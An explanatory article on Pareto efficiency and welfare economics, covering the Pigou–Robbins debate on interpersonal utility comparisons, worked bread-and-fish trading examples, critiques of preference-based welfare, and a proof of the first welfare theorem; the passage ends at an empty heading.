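# Pareto efficiency in welfare economics and why it cannot settle distributional choices

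## Why economists wanted a criterion that compares no one's welfare

Pareto efficiency is the standard economists most often use to judge how well an economy turns its resources into things people want. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The standard is named after Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist who stated it in 1906. It belongs to welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies, institutions and ways of sharing out resources.

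Applying the Pareto criterion doesn't require weighing some people's gains against other people's losses, as most policy judgements do. By the 1930s many economists doubted that a science should make such comparisons, and they looked for a way to keep giving advice without them.

The argument uses four terms. An *allocation* is a full description of who gets which goods and who produces what. In one allocation, for example, Ann bakes bread and eats it, while Ben makes wine and drinks it. A *preference* is one person's ranking of alternatives, such as Ann's ranking of a loaf of bread above a bottle of wine. *Ordinal utility* is a number that records the order of a person's preferences but not their strength, so scoring the loaf 2 and the bottle 1 for Ann gives the same information as scoring them 10 and 1. An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that one person's welfare, gain or loss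 is larger than another's, such as the judgement that the loaf does Ann more good than it would do Ben.

Ordinal utilities give no basis for comparing one person's welfare with another's. Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility from 1 to 2 and lowers Ben's from 3 to 1, so that their combined score falls from 4 to 3. Scoring Ann's two positions as 1 and 10 would fit her preferences equally well, but the same policy would then raise the combined score from 4 to 11.

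### Pigou's case for transfers

Earlier economists had freely compared different people's satisfactions, following the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions and laws by the total happiness they produced. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the fullest statement of this approach in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He reasoned that people meet their most pressing wants first, so each further pound of income brings a person less satisfaction than the one before. Moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one therefore raises total satisfaction, provided the country's total output does not shrink as a result. Pigou thought the gain was larger still, because much of what rich people enjoy is being richer than others, and they keep that if all rich incomes fall together.

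A footnote puts a version of this into algebra. Let *f* give the satisfaction a person gets from an income, let *A* be the average income of *n* people, and let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the amounts by which their incomes differ from the average. Expanding *f* around *A* gives:

total satisfaction = *n f*(*A*) + *f*′(*A*) Σ*a*ᵢ + ½ *f*″(*A*) Σ*a*ᵢ² + further terms

The deviations sum to zero, so the second term vanishes. Extra income brings less and less satisfaction, so *f*″ is negative, and the third term lowers the total more when incomes are more widely spread. Pigou claimed only that equality probably raises the total, since the later terms could matter. He acknowledged that the probability is low when many incomes are far from the average.

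The interpersonal comparison comes from using the same *f* for everybody. Suppose the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income. It is then worth ten times as much to someone on £100 as to someone on £1,000. But if the richer person has ten times the capacity for satisfaction, the pound is worth the same to both, and transferring it to the poorer person leaves total satisfaction unchanged. If the richer person has twenty times the capacity, the transfer lowers the total.

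Pigou knew the argument needed this assumption, and he limited the argument to people "of similar temperament". He conceded that the conclusion would be seriously doubtful if the rich and the poor were two races with different mental constitutions. He gave more attention to a milder objection, that upbringing has taught the rich to get more out of money. He replied that a lasting rise in income, especially one that lasts long enough for a new generation to grow up, develops the capacity to enjoy it. That may well be how tastes form, but the reply still presupposes that someone could tell whether the rich and the poor had become equally able to enjoy income.

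He thought the figures settled the matter for practical purposes. He roughly estimated that the 12,000 richest families in Britain received about a fifteenth of national income just before the First World War. A survey of working-class households in four industrial towns found that 16 per cent of their members lived on incomes too small for adequate subsistence, even if they spent every penny wisely.

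### Robbins's objection

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins accepted the law of diminishing marginal utility, which states that a person values each further unit of a good less. But the law only ranks one person's uses of money. To conclude that a pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, one has to compare the two men's valuations, and Robbins held that no observation could show how to do this.

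Robbins contrasted two disagreements. If we disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another at given prices, we can ask him, or offer him the choice and watch. If we disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another man gets from £2,000, asking them both is no help, because each may insist that his own is greater. A blood test would not measure their satisfaction either. Robbins also thought that economic theory did not need an answer. To explain why someone buys bread at sixpence a loaf, an economist has to know how that person ranks the bread against other uses of sixpence, but not how the buyer's satisfaction compares with the baker's.

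William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of utility theory, had already explained why people's choices cannot show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. In a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) reproduce, he supposed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If it felt everything more strongly in the same proportion, nobody could discover the difference. He concluded that every mind is inscrutable to every other. Robbins quoted the remark in 1938, and it has often been attributed to him, including by Sen in his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*.

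Robbins gave the example of a man from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a caste he considers inferior. Robbins thought we could call the claim hateful and warn that it leads to civil strife, but could not show that it was false. He regarded treating people as equally capable of satisfaction as a convention, which could be defended as convenient or morally obligatory but not as a finding.

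Robbins did not want economists to give up the convention. In his 1938 article, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his difference with the Oxford economist Roy Harrod as very slender. In passages reprinted in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he calls his politics "provisional utilitarianism" and agrees that economists should go on assuming equal capacity, so long as they admit that the assumption comes from ethics. The publisher is a free-market institute whose school of economics rejects such comparisons outright, which makes this evidence more convincing. The profession nevertheless treated his argument as something closer to a prohibition on such comparisons.

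Pigou (1951) answered late, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*. He granted that satisfactions have no unit of measurement and that choices reveal how one person ranks things but not how two people compare. But people brought up in the same country are much alike, on average, in many of the features that we can test, and he thought it reasonable to infer that they are probably much alike in other respects too. He needed to compare only representative members of groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and the citizens of Leeds, and made no claim about how any two individuals compare. His reply to a demand for proof was that nobody can prove that other people exist either.

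Pigou and Robbins are closer than textbooks suggest, since both would have a government treat citizens as equally capable of satisfaction. Pigou thought this equality was probably a fact, while Robbins considered it a moral convention. Jevons's thought experiment supports Robbins as far as evidence from choices goes. But Pigou relied on the general likeness of human beings, and any doubt strong enough to rule that out as evidence would also rule out much else that we accept. They disagree about whether anything counts against the man's claim in the caste example. Robbins's view implies that nothing does, whereas Pigou's implies that what we know of human likeness does.

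### Pareto's question and the new welfare economics

In the same article Pigou wrote that, if he was wrong, economists could still say that a group's welfare has risen when one person has more and nobody has less. But they could say nothing about transfers between rich and poor.

Decades earlier, Pareto had asked what an economist could say about social welfare without comparing one person's welfare with another's. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, calls this his "master stroke". The answer rests on unanimity. If a change benefits some people and harms none, an economist can recommend it without weighing anyone's loss. When no such change remains, an economist who makes no comparisons has nothing further to recommend. Pareto's motive for asking the question is less certain. Drakopoulos (2022), in *Value Judgements, Positivism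 and Utility Comparisons in Economics*, attributes it to positivism, the doctrine that every science should copy physics and exclude whatever it cannot observe. Pareto even replaced the word "utility" with his own term, "ophelimity", to avoid the older word's associations. Blaug suspects the same motive but treats it as conjecture, because so little evidence survives about the origins of Pareto's thinking.

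For a generation, few economists took up Pareto's idea, and it coexisted with Pigou's approach. It became prominent in the 1930s through Robbins's essay and a pair of articles in which John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on ordinal utility alone. If economists could explain what people buy without measuring how strongly they want it, they had less reason to keep the stronger notion of utility that Pigou's sums required. *John R. Hicks' Contribution to Economics* (Baumol, 1972) notes that Hicks and Allen were unaware that Eugen Slutsky had anticipated their work.

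In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), Hicks agreed with Robbins about comparisons of welfare but disliked where that seemed to lead. If every verdict on policy merely expressed the investigator's own values, economists would have an excuse for avoiding live issues, and he feared "the euthanasia of our science". He likened judging welfare across many people to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. An investigator could replace them with one of his own, as Hicks thought prophets and social reformers do. He could combine the readings, as Marshall and Pigou had, but he would have to choose how to weight them, and equal weights are only one option. Or he could consider only changes that raise some readings and lower none.

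Hicks took the last course. He defined an optimum as an organisation of the economy in which each person is as well off as possible, given that no permitted change may harm anyone. He also saw at once that there are indefinitely many such optima, and that they differ in how they distribute wealth.

A more immediate problem was that nearly every real policy hurts somebody, so a rule that approves only harmless changes can seldom approve anything. The test case was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had protected landlords from imported grain. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain outweighed the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied the next year that economists didn't need to compare people's welfare, because they could ask instead whether the winners were able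 to compensate the losers. Hicks adopted the idea, and it became the most contested part of what its proponents called the "new welfare economics". Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson instead added an explicit ethical ranking of distributions.

The new school's official programme excluded the question of how income was shared. Mongin, in *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?*, describes the school as leaving that question to politicians, or to economists speaking as citizens. Sen finds this turn strange. Critics of the older school could have objected that it added up satisfactions without regard to who had them. They instead attacked comparisons of welfare between people, and so discarded information that any judgement about distribution would need.

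### Whether the criterion is free of values

Robbins had objected to presenting ethical premises as science, and the new welfare economists believed they had met his objection. Mongin (2018) argues, however, that the separation of economics from ethics that Robbins proposed clashed with the school's own basic assumptions. *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics* (Hands 2013) reconstructs the sharpest exchange on this point, which took place in the early 1990s between the historian of economics Mark Blaug and the Dutch economist Pieter Hennipman.

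Blaug held that the concept of Pareto efficiency contains three value judgements: that each person is the best judge of their own welfare, that social welfare consists only of the welfare of individuals, and that one may not compare the welfare of different individuals. Anyone who calls an economy "efficient" has already accepted all three, so he considered the contrast between neutral efficiency and value-laden fairness a pretence.

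Hennipman took up a defence that Chris Archibald had offered in 1959. An economist can investigate whether a given arrangement satisfies people's wants as fully as the available means allow. The answer is a matter of fact, and it becomes advice only for someone who already favours satisfying those wants. Hennipman added that efficiency is not always welcome, since one may well prefer an inefficient Gestapo to an efficient one. The example does not quite fit Pareto's standard, which counts the victims' preferences like everyone else's. A more effective secret police harms its victims, so the change would not be a Pareto improvement.

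Hands declines to say who was right, because Hennipman and Blaug were often answering different questions. Hennipman used "normative" to mean "ethical". Blaug sometimes did too, but sometimes he also counted rules about how scientists ought to work as normative. The third item on his list is arguably such a rule, because it is a judgement about what economists' tools can measure. Hands agrees with Blaug that anyone who uses the criterion to recommend a policy has to hold that satisfying people's preferences is good.

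That seems right, and it is consistent with Hennipman's point. "No one could gain here without someone losing" is a factual claim about an economy and the preferences of the people in it. Concluding that the government should therefore leave things as they are, or that this counts as an improvement, goes beyond a factual claim. Hicks moved between the two kinds of statement in a single sentence in 1939, writing that harmless changes increase economic welfare "from any point of view" and then correcting himself to say that they increase the system's efficiency.

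Some later economists stopped claiming neutrality and defended the criterion on ethical grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, many specialists in public economics, including Joseph Stiglitz (1987) and Stephen Coate (2000), held that Pareto's criterion is the core ethical principle on which economists should base their evaluations, and that their job is to expose inefficiency wherever institutions and policies create it. The entry presents this as an earlier position and contrasts it with recent work that builds distribution into the evaluation of policy. Most economists, according to Drakopoulos, still reject interpersonal comparisons in principle, but the usual case for progressive income tax depends on them.

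## What a Pareto improvement and Pareto efficiency are

The Pareto criterion compares two allocations using only each person's own ranking of them. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* when it is feasible and there is no feasible Pareto improvement on it. "Feasible" means that the economy has the resources to bring the allocation about. For example, when people divide a fixed stock of goods, their shares can't add up to more than the stock.

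The requirement that no one be made worse off applies to everyone, including people who have no say in the change. *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, a philosophical critique, gives the example of a man who buys a slave from another man. Both men agree freely and expect to gain, but the sale is not a Pareto improvement if it leaves the slave worse off.

In symbols, let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be person *i*'s ordinal utility in allocation *x*. The definitions below follow Levin (2006), in *General Equilibrium*, and add the weak form of efficiency and a term for pairs that the criterion cannot rank. For feasible allocations *x* and *y*:

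- *y* is a Pareto improvement on *x* if *u*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every person *i*, and *u*ⱼ(*y*) > *u*ⱼ(*x*) for at least one person *j*.
- *x* is Pareto efficient if no feasible *y* is a Pareto improvement on *x*.
- *x* is weakly Pareto efficient if no feasible *y* has *u*ᵢ(*y*) > *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every person *i*.
- *x* and *y* are *Pareto-incomparable* if someone prefers *x* and someone else prefers *y*.

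Each inequality compares a person's utility only with that same person's utility in another allocation, so ordinal utility is enough.

The weak and strong forms can differ when someone holds goods they have no use for. Suppose Ana owns all the bread and all the fish but cares only about bread, while Ben would enjoy either. Giving Ben the fish would help him without making her worse off, so her owning everything is not Pareto efficient. It is still weakly efficient, because Ana already has all the bread, so no change could make both of them better off. The encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* uses the weak form, calling a situation optimal if no feasible alternative makes everyone better off. The difference disappears if people can divide goods finely and always want more of each, since anyone who gains from a change could then pass a little of the gain to everyone else. From here on, "efficient"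 means the strong form.

Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces Pareto's definition to an 1894 article in which Pareto converted people's satisfactions into quantities of a single good and added them up. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions can't be added. By 1906 Pareto was defining the maximum as a position from which any small movement benefits some people and harms others. The modern definition also covers large changes.

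### Trading loaves for fish

Suppose Ana and Ben have 12 loaves and 12 fish between them. Each cares only about their own bundle and ranks bundles by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of fish. A bundle of 10 loaves and 2 fish, written (10, 2), scores 20.

A person's *endowment* is what they own before any trade. If Ana's endowment is (10, 2) and Ben's is (2, 10), each scores 20. If Ana gives Ben four loaves for four fish, each has (6, 6) and scores 36, so the trade is a Pareto improvement.

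Trade can also help both of them even when one is much richer. Suppose Ana starts with (11, 7) and Ben with (1, 5), for scores of 77 and 5. Ana gives Ben two loaves for two fish, which leaves her with (9, 9) and him with (3, 3). Her score rises to 81 and his to 9. Both rise by four, but the scores are ordinal, so this doesn't mean Ana and Ben gain equally.

These trades work because Ana and Ben value bread differently in terms of fish. Giving up a small quantity *d* of bread lowers a person's score by *d* times their number of fish, and receiving a small quantity *e* of fish raises it by *e* times their number of loaves. The two effects cancel when *e*/*d* equals fish divided by loaves, a rate economists call the *marginal rate of substitution*. At (10, 2), Ana's rate is 0.2, so she would give up a little bread for anything over 0.2 fish per loaf. At (2, 10), Ben's rate is 5, so he would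 give up to 5 fish per loaf for a little bread. A small trade at any rate between 0.2 and 5 fish per loaf benefits both.

Such opportunities run out when the two rates are equal. If Ana has *l* loaves and *f* fish, Ben has what is left, and the condition is:

*f*/*l* = (12 − *f*)/(12 − *l*)

Multiplying out gives *f* = *l*, so Ana must have as many fish as loaves, and then Ben does too. Each of them would swap one fish for one loaf, so neither has anything to offer that the other values more.

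Equal rates rule out only small mutual gains, so large rearrangements need a separate check. Suppose Ana has (*a*, *a*) and Ben has (12 − *a*, 12 − *a*). Two numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal, so Ana needs at least 2*a* items, counting loaves and fish together, to keep her score of *a*². Ben needs at least 24 − 2*a* to keep his. Together they need all 24 available items. Raising either score without lowering the other would take more than 24, so every such allocation is efficient.

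Economists usually draw this in an Edgeworth box, a rectangle whose sides are the total quantities of the two goods. Each point in the box is one way of dividing them, with Ana's bundle measured from the bottom left corner and Ben's from the top right. The efficient allocations form the diagonal between those corners. An indifference curve joins bundles that a person likes equally, and at each point on the diagonal except the corners, one of Ana's curves just touches one of Ben's. According to Mornati, Pareto also described his maximum as the point where two traders' curves touch.

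Levin uses "contract curve" for the part of the efficient set that both people prefer to their endowments. If Ana starts with (10, 2) and Ben with (2, 10), the curve runs from Ana having about 4.5 of each good to her having about 7.5. If they start with (11, 7) and (1, 5), it runs from about 8.8 to about 9.8. Two people who bargain until no mutual gain is left should end up on the curve, so the endowments largely determine who ends up rich.

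The equal-rates test applies when both people hold some of each good. If Ana wanted only bread and Ben wanted only fish, it would be efficient for her to have all the bread and him all the fish. They would value a loaf very differently, but Ben would have no bread left to sell her.

The allocation in which Ana owns everything is also efficient. She has (12, 12) and scores 144, while Ben has nothing and scores 0. Any gift to Ben that raised his score would lower hers. Levin concludes more generally that an allocation in which one person has everything can be Pareto efficient, because the criterion excludes only allocations that miss opportunities for mutual gain.

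| Ana's bundle | Ben's bundle | Ana's score | Ben's score | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (2, 10) | 20 | 20 | No |
| (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 36 | 36 | Yes |
| (11, 7) | (1, 5) | 77 | 5 | No |
| (9, 9) | (3, 3) | 81 | 9 | Yes |
| (12, 12) | (0, 0) | 144 | 0 | Yes |

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all efficient outcomes, and economists often plot it as combinations of people's utilities. In this example Ana's utility is *a*² and Ben's is (12 − *a*)², so the frontier is the curve √*u*(Ana) + √*u*(Ben) = 12. It slopes downwards because along it one person can gain only if the other loses. Its curvature is meaningless, because taking the square root of every score would preserve both people's rankings and turn the curve into a straight line. The scores add up to 144 when Ana owns everything and 72 when she and Ben share equally, but this difference is meaningless for the same reason.

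### Efficient does not mean better than inefficient

In the inefficient allocation, Ana has (10, 2) and Ben has (2, 10). Moving to the efficient allocation, where Ana has (9, 9) and Ben has (3, 3), would raise Ana's score from 20 to 81 but lower Ben's from 20 to 9. The two allocations are Pareto-incomparable, so the move is not a Pareto improvement, even though it replaces an inefficient allocation with an efficient one.

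*Welfare Economics* argues that nobody would want society to settle for a non-optimal situation, since there is always an alternative that everyone prefers. That is a good reason to move from (10, 2) and (2, 10) to an allocation both people prefer, such as (6, 6) each, but not to (9, 9) and (3, 3), which Ben would refuse. The entry also compares choosing an allocation at random to throwing darts at a board with no chance of hitting an optimum. In the Edgeworth box, the efficient allocations form a line, which has no area, so a random dart would miss it. Reaching the line is therefore an achievement, but Ben may care more about where on the line the economy ends up than about whether it gets there.

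The same pattern appears in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither acted selfishly. *Evaluating outcomes*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, gives a version with two farmers, Anil and Bala. Each can control pests with either a chemical called Toxic Tide or integrated pest control, which relies on beneficial insects. The first number in each cell below is Anil's payoff and the second is Bala's.

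| | Bala uses integrated control | Bala uses Toxic Tide |
|---|---|---|
| **Anil uses integrated control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anil uses Toxic Tide** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Bala uses integrated control, Anil gets 4 from using the chemical Toxic Tide and 3 from integrated control. If Bala uses Toxic Tide, Anil gets 2 from using it too and 1 from integrated control. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* explains that Anil would get 1 because Bala's chemical kills the insects that integrated control needs. Bala faces the same choice, so both farmers use Toxic Tide and get 2 each.

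That outcome is inefficient because both farmers would prefer 3 each. The other three outcomes are efficient. Any change from 3 each harms at least one farmer. Any change from the outcome that gives Anil 4 and Bala 1 harms Anil, and any change from the reverse outcome harms Bala. Ana and Ben could agree on a trade and exchange the goods at the same time, but Anil and Bala choose separately, and each does better by using the chemical.

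The game also shows why "incomparable" doesn't mean "equally good". The outcome with payoffs of 4 and 1 is Pareto-incomparable with both 2 each and 3 each. If incomparable outcomes were equally good, 2 each and 3 each would have to be equally good, but both farmers prefer 3 each.

Sometimes only one outcome is Pareto efficient. In one outcome of another CORE Econ game, one farmer grows cassava, the other grows rice, and each gets 6. Both prefer this to every other outcome, so it is the only efficient one. But an outcome can be best for everybody only if nobody has to give anything up for it, which is not the case when people divide a fixed stock of bread and fish.

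### Productive efficiency, surplus and fairness

An economy has *productive efficiency* when it cannot make more of one thing without making less of another or using more inputs. *Welfare Economics* applies this version of Pareto's idea to models that contain firms but no consumers. Productive efficiency is weaker than Pareto efficiency, which also depends on what people want. Bakers and fishermen might waste nothing in producing 12 loaves and 12 fish, but if Ana ends up with 10 loaves and 2 fish and Ben with 2 loaves and 10 fish, both could still gain by trading. Producing the wrong mix of goods is also Pareto inefficient, as when everyone wants more fish and less bread and the economy could make the switch.

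Adam Smith and Pigou judged an economy by the value of its total output, and applied economists often look for the largest *surplus*, which is the money value of a good to its users minus the cost of supplying it. Suppose Ben has a concert ticket worth £20 to him and £50 to Ana. Giving it to Ana raises the surplus by £30 whether or not she pays. It is a Pareto improvement only if she pays Ben between £20 and £50, so that neither is worse off. If the organisers let Ben give the ticket away but forbid any payment, leaving it with him is Pareto efficient, even though the surplus would be larger if Ana had it.

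CORE Econ's *The rules of the game* describes a farmer, Angela, who works land that belongs to Bruno. It assumes that the rate at which she would trade grain for free time doesn't depend on how much grain she has. The surplus is therefore largest when she takes 16 hours of free time a day, however she and Bruno divide the grain, and those allocations are also Pareto efficient. Most people's valuations do depend on how much they have, so the size of the surplus usually can't be separated so cleanly from its division.

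Pareto efficiency is a separate test from fairness. A distribution in which some people starve while others have more than enough is Pareto efficient as long as all the food goes to people who enjoy it at least a little, because feeding the hungry would mean taking food from someone who wants it. CORE Econ points out that we might call this distribution inefficient in everyday speech. Under the Pareto definition, however, a change that takes even one mouthful from a well-fed person who wants it is not an improvement, no matter how much the food would help someone else.

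### What "better off" means

Hockett (2008), in *Pareto versus Welfare*, argues that the Pareto criteria cannot be applied without a standard of "better off". Most people who apply them treat a person as better off in whichever allocation that person prefers. Mornati explains that Pareto himself used "ophelimity" for a thing's power to satisfy a desire and "utility" for its power to do someone objective good, for instance by improving their health. His economic optimum used only ophelimity, so a cigarette counts as a gain to a smoker who wants it, however much it harms them.

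*Equity and the Pareto Principle* objects that what a person wants may not be in their interest, as when a small child wants to play in a busy street. Even a person whose desires were all fulfilled over a lifetime might have had a better life with different desires, if their outlook was narrow. The paper still accepts preferences as a guide, because it presumes that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but it allows evidence to override that presumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference makes up a person's well-being, though several defend refined versions of the theory.

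The most obvious problem is that people can have mistaken beliefs. Suppose Ben's fish have gone bad and neither he nor Ana knows it. She still prefers (6, 6) to (10, 2), so their trade counts as a Pareto improvement even though the fish will make her ill.

One reply is to use the preferences people would have if they knew more. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the theory that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. *Actual* preferences are the ones people have. *Informed* preferences are those they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. *Ideal* preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. He defends the informed version, which handles the bad fish easily because Ana would have kept her bread if she had known.

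Critics reply that economists often can't work out what someone's informed preferences are. It is hard to say, for example, how much a person would save for old age if they thought clearly about it, because people choose inconsistently and no fact about them settles which choices to trust. Fumagalli answers with Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method, which treats one option as clearly better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone's choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, the economist leaves the question open, unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. This seems a reasonable way to avoid inventing preferences for people, but it makes the Pareto criterion harder to apply. When it is unclear which of two options is better for Ana, an economist can't confirm that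 a change from one to the other leaves her no worse off, and so finds fewer Pareto improvements.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give up the claim that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. They treat preferences as evidence of welfare, which is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Economists can then use preferences without first settling what welfare is. Sarch's *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) replies that someone still has to show that preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence there is. Fumagalli adds that this is hard to show without some theory of welfare to check preferences against, and notes that Hausman concedes that these conditions often fail to hold. The evidential view is most convincing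 for familiar goods such as bread, since buyers soon learn whether they like what they bought, and less so for choices people make only once, which give them no such chance to learn.

Preferences can also adapt to hardship. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes an Indian woman, Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. She later left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. If people come to prefer what they are used to, an economist who relies on their preferences may see no gain in relieving their deprivation.

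Vasanti's case is less clear, however. She disliked the abuse even while she put up with it, so a safe way out might have been an improvement by her own standards at the time. Her staying may reflect her options more than her wishes. The later change was in her view of what she was entitled to, and a criterion that uses only preferences does not take entitlements into account.

Economists also cannot discount people's reported satisfaction just because their circumstances are difficult. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* cites growing evidence that disabled people report welfare as high as other people's, and sometimes higher. Treating those reports as adaptation would mean assuming in advance that disabled people must be worse off. The objection from adaptation is strongest when there is independent evidence that something has distorted a person's judgement, for example if they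 change their mind once better options or information appear.

Another difficulty arises when people care how others are doing. The bread-and-fish example follows the standard theory in assuming that Ana and Ben care only about their own bundles. Suppose instead that Ben resents Ana's being richer, and she finds an extra loaf, which takes nothing from him. He would rather she hadn't found it, so her gain is no longer a Pareto improvement. If such resentment is common, hardly any change will be a Pareto improvement.

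John Harsanyi, an economist who defended a form of utilitarianism, proposed leaving out antisocial preferences such as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". In the debate that Fumagalli describes, opponents reply that what is good for a person differs from what is morally good, and Bernheim adds that economists have no special expertise in morality. Ignoring Ben's envy makes Ana's windfall an improvement again, but it requires a moral judgement about which preferences should count. Including his envy avoids that judgement, but it means that one person's envy can stop another person's gain from qualifying as a Pareto improvement.

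Hausman and McPherson's view suggests a less moralistic reason to set some of these preferences aside. If Ben's preference is about Ana's life and not his own, it is poor evidence of how well he is doing. This reason doesn't cover every case, since envy can make the envious person miserable. Whatever standard economists choose, Hockett warns that they should use the same one to decide who is better off and who is worse off.

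Sympathy can also change whether an allocation is efficient. If Ana owns all the bread and fish but it distresses her to see Ben go hungry, giving him some could leave both of them better off, so her owning everything may no longer be efficient. An economist who ignored all preferences about other people's lives would have to ignore her sympathy as well as his envy, and would again count it as efficient for her to keep everything.

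## How competitive markets reach an efficient allocation

Two people with bread and fish can bargain until no mutual gain is left, but millions of people cannot all bargain with one another or even find out what the others want. The *first welfare theorem* describes how prices could make such bargaining unnecessary. If everyone faces the same prices and treats them as fixed, and if supply equals demand in every market at those prices, the resulting allocation is Pareto efficient.

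Economists call such a situation a *competitive equilibrium*. It consists of prices and an allocation that meet three conditions:

- Each person has the bundle they like best among those they can afford.
- Each firm has chosen the production plan that earns it the most profit.
- Every market clears, so people want exactly as much of each good as there is.

People and firms are *price-takers*, which means they assume that their own buying and selling won't change prices. Many authors call a competitive equilibrium a Walrasian equilibrium, after Léon Walras, the French economist who first described an economy as a system of equations in which supply equals demand in every market. Only relative prices matter, because doubling every price would also double the value of what people own, so they could afford the same bundles as before.

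### The price of a loaf

Suppose again that Ana starts with 10 loaves and 2 fish, Ben starts with 2 loaves and 10 fish, and each scores a bundle by multiplying loaves by fish. Let a loaf cost *p* fish. Each of them does best by trading until one more loaf is worth exactly *p* fish to them, which happens when they spend half their wealth on bread and half on fish. Ana's endowment is worth 10*p* + 2 fish and Ben's is worth 2*p* + 10, so together they want this many loaves:

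(10*p* + 2)/2*p* + (2*p* + 10)/2*p* = 6 + 6/*p*

There are 12 loaves, so the market clears only at *p* = 1. At *p* = 2, they would want a total of only 9 loaves, and 18 fish when only 12 exist.

At a price of 1, each has wealth of 12 and buys 6 loaves and 6 fish. If Ana instead starts with (11, 7) and Ben with (1, 5), the price is still 1, because both spend half their wealth on bread and the total stock is the same. Ana then has 18 to spend and buys (9, 9), while Ben has 6 and buys (3, 3). Both allocations are efficient.

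Two people who can trade bread and fish at a price of one fish per loaf don't need to know anything about each other. Each trades until a loaf is worth one fish to them, so they end up valuing a loaf equally and no small swap can benefit both. The same reasoning applies to a million people who all face one price. But it covers only small swaps between people who hold some of both goods, and it leaves out firms. A full proof has to cover every possible rearrangement.

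### The proof

The proof shows that any Pareto improvement on a competitive equilibrium would cost more, at the equilibrium prices, than everyone's combined wealth. Nothing the economy can produce costs that much, so no such improvement is possible. The steps below follow Quint's *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs* (2014), with small changes.

Let *p* now stand for the whole list of prices, so that *p*·*x* is the cost of a bundle *x*. Person *i* has endowment *e*ᵢ and chooses bundle *x*ᵢ. Firm *j* chooses production plan *y*ⱼ, which counts outputs as positive and inputs as negative, so *p*·*y*ⱼ is its profit. People own the firms and receive all the profits. Person *i*'s wealth *w*ᵢ is therefore the value of their endowment plus their share of profits, and everyone's wealth adds up to:

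Σ*w*ᵢ = *p*·Σ*e*ᵢ + *p*·Σ*y*ⱼ

Now suppose that some other feasible allocation, with bundles *x*′ᵢ and production plans *y*′ⱼ, is a Pareto improvement.

1. At least one person prefers their new bundle. They chose the best bundle they could afford, so they could not have afforded this one: *p*·*x*′ᵢ > *w*ᵢ.
2. Everyone else likes their new bundle at least as much as the old one. It must cost at least their whole wealth: *p*·*x*′ᵢ ≥ *w*ᵢ. If it cost less, they could spend the leftover money on a slightly different bundle that they liked even more. That bundle would also be better than the one they chose, which contradicts their having chosen the best.
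3. Adding these costs over everyone gives *p*·Σ*x*′ᵢ > Σ*w*ᵢ.
4. The new allocation is feasible, so people receive no more of any good than the endowments and the new production plans supply. Its cost is therefore at most *p*·Σ*e*ᵢ + *p*·Σ*y*′ⱼ.
5. Each firm had already chosen its most profitable plan, so the new plans earn no more than the old ones. The cost is therefore at most *p*·Σ*e*ᵢ + *p*·Σ*y*ⱼ, which is Σ*w*ᵢ.

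The new allocation would have to cost both more than Σ*w*ᵢ and no more than Σ*w*ᵢ. That is impossible, so no Pareto improvement exists.

The example of Ana and Ben illustrates the proof. When both prices are 1, a bundle's cost equals the number of items in it, so their combined wealth is 24. By the earlier count, raising one score without lowering the other would take more than 24 items, which would cost more than their combined wealth.

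To include firms, suppose a farm opens that can grow two extra loaves from each fish it uses as fertiliser. If loaves and fish still cost the same, the farm would profit on every fish and want to buy them without limit. The price of a loaf therefore has to fall to half a fish, where the farm breaks even. The 12 loaves and 12 fish are then worth 6 + 12 = 18 fish. Ana and Ben spend half of that on each good, so they want 18 loaves and 9 fish, which the farm supplies by turning 3 fish into 6 loaves. Since two loaves cost the same as one fish, using more or less fertiliser doesn't change the total value of the goods. Every allocation the economy can reach therefore costs at most 18 fish. A Pareto improvement would have to cost more, so none is possible.

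### Which step needs which assumption

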